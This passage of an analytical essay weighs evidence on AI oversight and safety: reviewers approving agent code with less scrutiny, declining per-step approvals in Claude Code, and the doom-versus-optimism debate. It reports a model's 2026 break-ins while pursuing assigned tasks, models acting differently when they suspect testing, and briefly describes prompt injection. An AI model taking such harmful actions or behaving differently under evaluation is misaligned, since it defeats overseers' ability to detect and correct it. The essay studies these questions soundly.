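Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality. If updates during 2025 improved the agents, as their makers intended, reviewers were right to approve more. Better code could also explain the drop in comments, because reviewers comment mostly when they find something wrong. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests growing backlogs.

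Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites figures Anthropic published in February 2026 on its own users. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. Resilient Cyber thinks they deliberately switched from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That can be a sensible way to supervise, but it works only for mistakes that a person notices in time. The longest turns also nearly doubled in length within three months, to over 45 minutes, so Claude may now take many more actions before someone interrupts it.

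By August 2026 the company was removing many of these approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. In Anthropic's testing, the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. Delegating the checks can therefore reduce risk if people were checking badly.

People often check AI agents' work badly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Other users take fluent prose or citations as a sign of accuracy. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes oversight as improvised habits that begin when a developer configures the agent and continue through later checks, so a fall in formal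 approvals may overstate the loss of supervision. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output will overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts, and that approval without comprehension is "meaningless".

Less checking raises the danger only if its effect outweighs the improvement in the models. Suppose an agent makes 40 dangerous errors in 40,000 tasks, and people catch 36 and miss 4. A later agent makes 10 in the same number of tasks, but people check less, so they catch 5 and miss 5.

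| | Dangerous errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent, careful reviewers | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Later agent, relaxed reviewers | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The later agent is four times safer, and people catch and report 86 percent fewer errors, but more errors get through. A manager who sees only the reported errors would miss this increase, just as the supervisor who saw a bank's steady Value at Risk missed the doubling of its possible loss in a crash.

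No study has measured the last column for AI. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that people delegate more as they gain experience, and suggests that they inspect some work less closely. It is unknown whether this has made serious harm more likely.

The concern is older than Minsky-style models of AI. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, drew attention to an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that applied the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" to AI. An organisation that relaxes a safety rule and sees no harm follow comes to treat the relaxed rule as normal. Investigators of the Challenger space shuttle disaster found this kind of pattern. Rehberger and Willison were concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read.

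### Where the two cases differ

Developers can rerun a model, which gives them a large advantage over economists. Stock and Watson had to calculate what the 1990s would have been like with the shocks of the 1970s. Anthropic could return Mythos 5 to the middle of its break-in, change the evidence and watch what it did. As a result, outsiders know more about what caused one break-in than economists have learned in decades about what caused the moderation.

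Reruns are less of an advantage when a model behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested. Benati and Surico showed a similar problem in economics, where economists cannot learn the effect of a policy from equations that describe people who expect a different one. Karnofsky compares the problem with tests to that of King Lear, who learned how two of his daughters would treat him only after he had given them his kingdom. *Agents of Chaos* adds that existing safety tests for agents are often too constrained and hard to relate to real use. Reruns are strong evidence about failures that developers already know how to recreate, but much weaker evidence about other failures.

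People can also learn from near misses before a catastrophe happens. Suppose investigators have found ten, and all ended harmlessly. If each had about a 26 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of all ten ending harmlessly, so the number of near misses alone does not prove much. But investigators can ask what stopped the harm in each case and whether it would do so again.

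The economy had near misses too, and many people took the Federal Reserve's successes before 2000 as proof that it could handle the next crisis. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion piece on the AI incidents, argues that they are "easy to dismiss" because no serious harm followed. In 2026 the companies did treat them at least partly as warnings, and changed how they test and monitor models. This difference favours AI as long as companies keep looking for such warnings.

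AI capabilities change much faster than the structure of an economy. Economic volatility in ordinary American quarters has stayed low for four decades, so data from one decade were useful for predicting the next. A developer may replace an AI model within months, and a model from 2022 is a poor guide to one from 2026. This weakens forecasts of danger as much as forecasts that models will stay safe because they have been safe. A forecast based on Mythos 5's behaviour, for example, would have been wrong within months, because its successors took severely harmful actions much less often in the same recreated situation.

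Part of the moderation lasted, which is a reason to take a good record seriously. Stock and Watson feared that turbulence would return, but in ordinary quarters it never did. By analogy, the improvement in how models handle everyday requests is probably real, and people who expect it to vanish are probably wrong in the same way the sceptics of the moderation were. This supports claims 2 and 3 for ordinary behaviour. The same history does not support claim 4, because deep recessions still happened.

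### What calm years do count against

The best case for optimism starts from theories that predicted trouble by now. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacks Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's view that AI systems trained by present methods will end up with alien aims and kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and his co-authors, who work at the AI company Mechanize, argue that a theory that makes no testable predictions about earlier systems is unfalsifiable in practice. They say Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily developers would make capable language models friendly, then said their theory had been compatible with friendliness all along.

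Their example is a colleague who brings homemade biscuits to the office. He might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. They add that developers made models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding faults and fixing them, and expect this to continue. They place Microsoft in the wide range between a powerless system and one that could conquer the world, and argue that AI systems will pass through that range while people can still correct them.

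Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) had already answered part of this with a dialogue about a Ponzi scheme. Every investor who withdrew after two years received 144 percent of their investment, and the scheme's spokesman calls it empirical to expect the same for the next investors. But an honest fund and a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money would have made the same payments. Telling them apart takes knowledge of how frauds work, which cannot be learned from the payments alone.

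The essay answers the charge of unfalsifiability with the example of a person running blindly towards a cliff. An onlooker may be unable to predict whether the runner will be falling in five seconds, but that does not make "the runner will fly" a better theory.

A calculation shows how much each side is right about. Suppose that in 2022 someone gave equal weight to three views:

| View held in 2022 | Chance of four quiet years on this view | Weight after four quiet years |
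|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of happening each year | 6% | 3% |
| Catastrophe comes only when models reach an ability they do not yet have | 100% | 48.5% |
| No catastrophe will come | 100% | 48.5% |

The quiet years have nearly eliminated the prediction of early catastrophe, and anyone who held it should say so. They don't change the relative weights of the other two views. Barnett and colleagues would object that the prediction of late catastrophe never deserved a third of the weight, and that people who adopt it only after the early one fails are protecting their theory from the evidence. That objection is fair, but it concerns the starting weights, which the record can't determine. For the late view to gain weight, its holders have to predict something about the models in between, such as hidden aims that appear as ability grows, and turn out to be right.

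Few people may actually argue from past harmlessness alone. One reader who reviewed Yudkowsky's essay looked for people who had argued this way in 2024 and found none. Optimists more often argue, as Barnett and colleagues do, that developers have learned how to correct models, which is a claim about causes. The break-ins of 2026 fit their view that the most plausible dangers already have precedents in existing systems, since the models were pursuing the tasks they had been given. The break-ins fit less well with their confidence that developers can learn from releasing models, because Anthropic's tests before release had not led it to expect behaviour that severe.

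People can also revise their estimate of a danger because of a calm period and remain worried. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives a lower estimate of the danger from AI than its writer held five years earlier, mainly because of how language models turned out. The writer still guesses that the work of aligning AI is 10 to 20 percent done and does not expect it to be finished in time.
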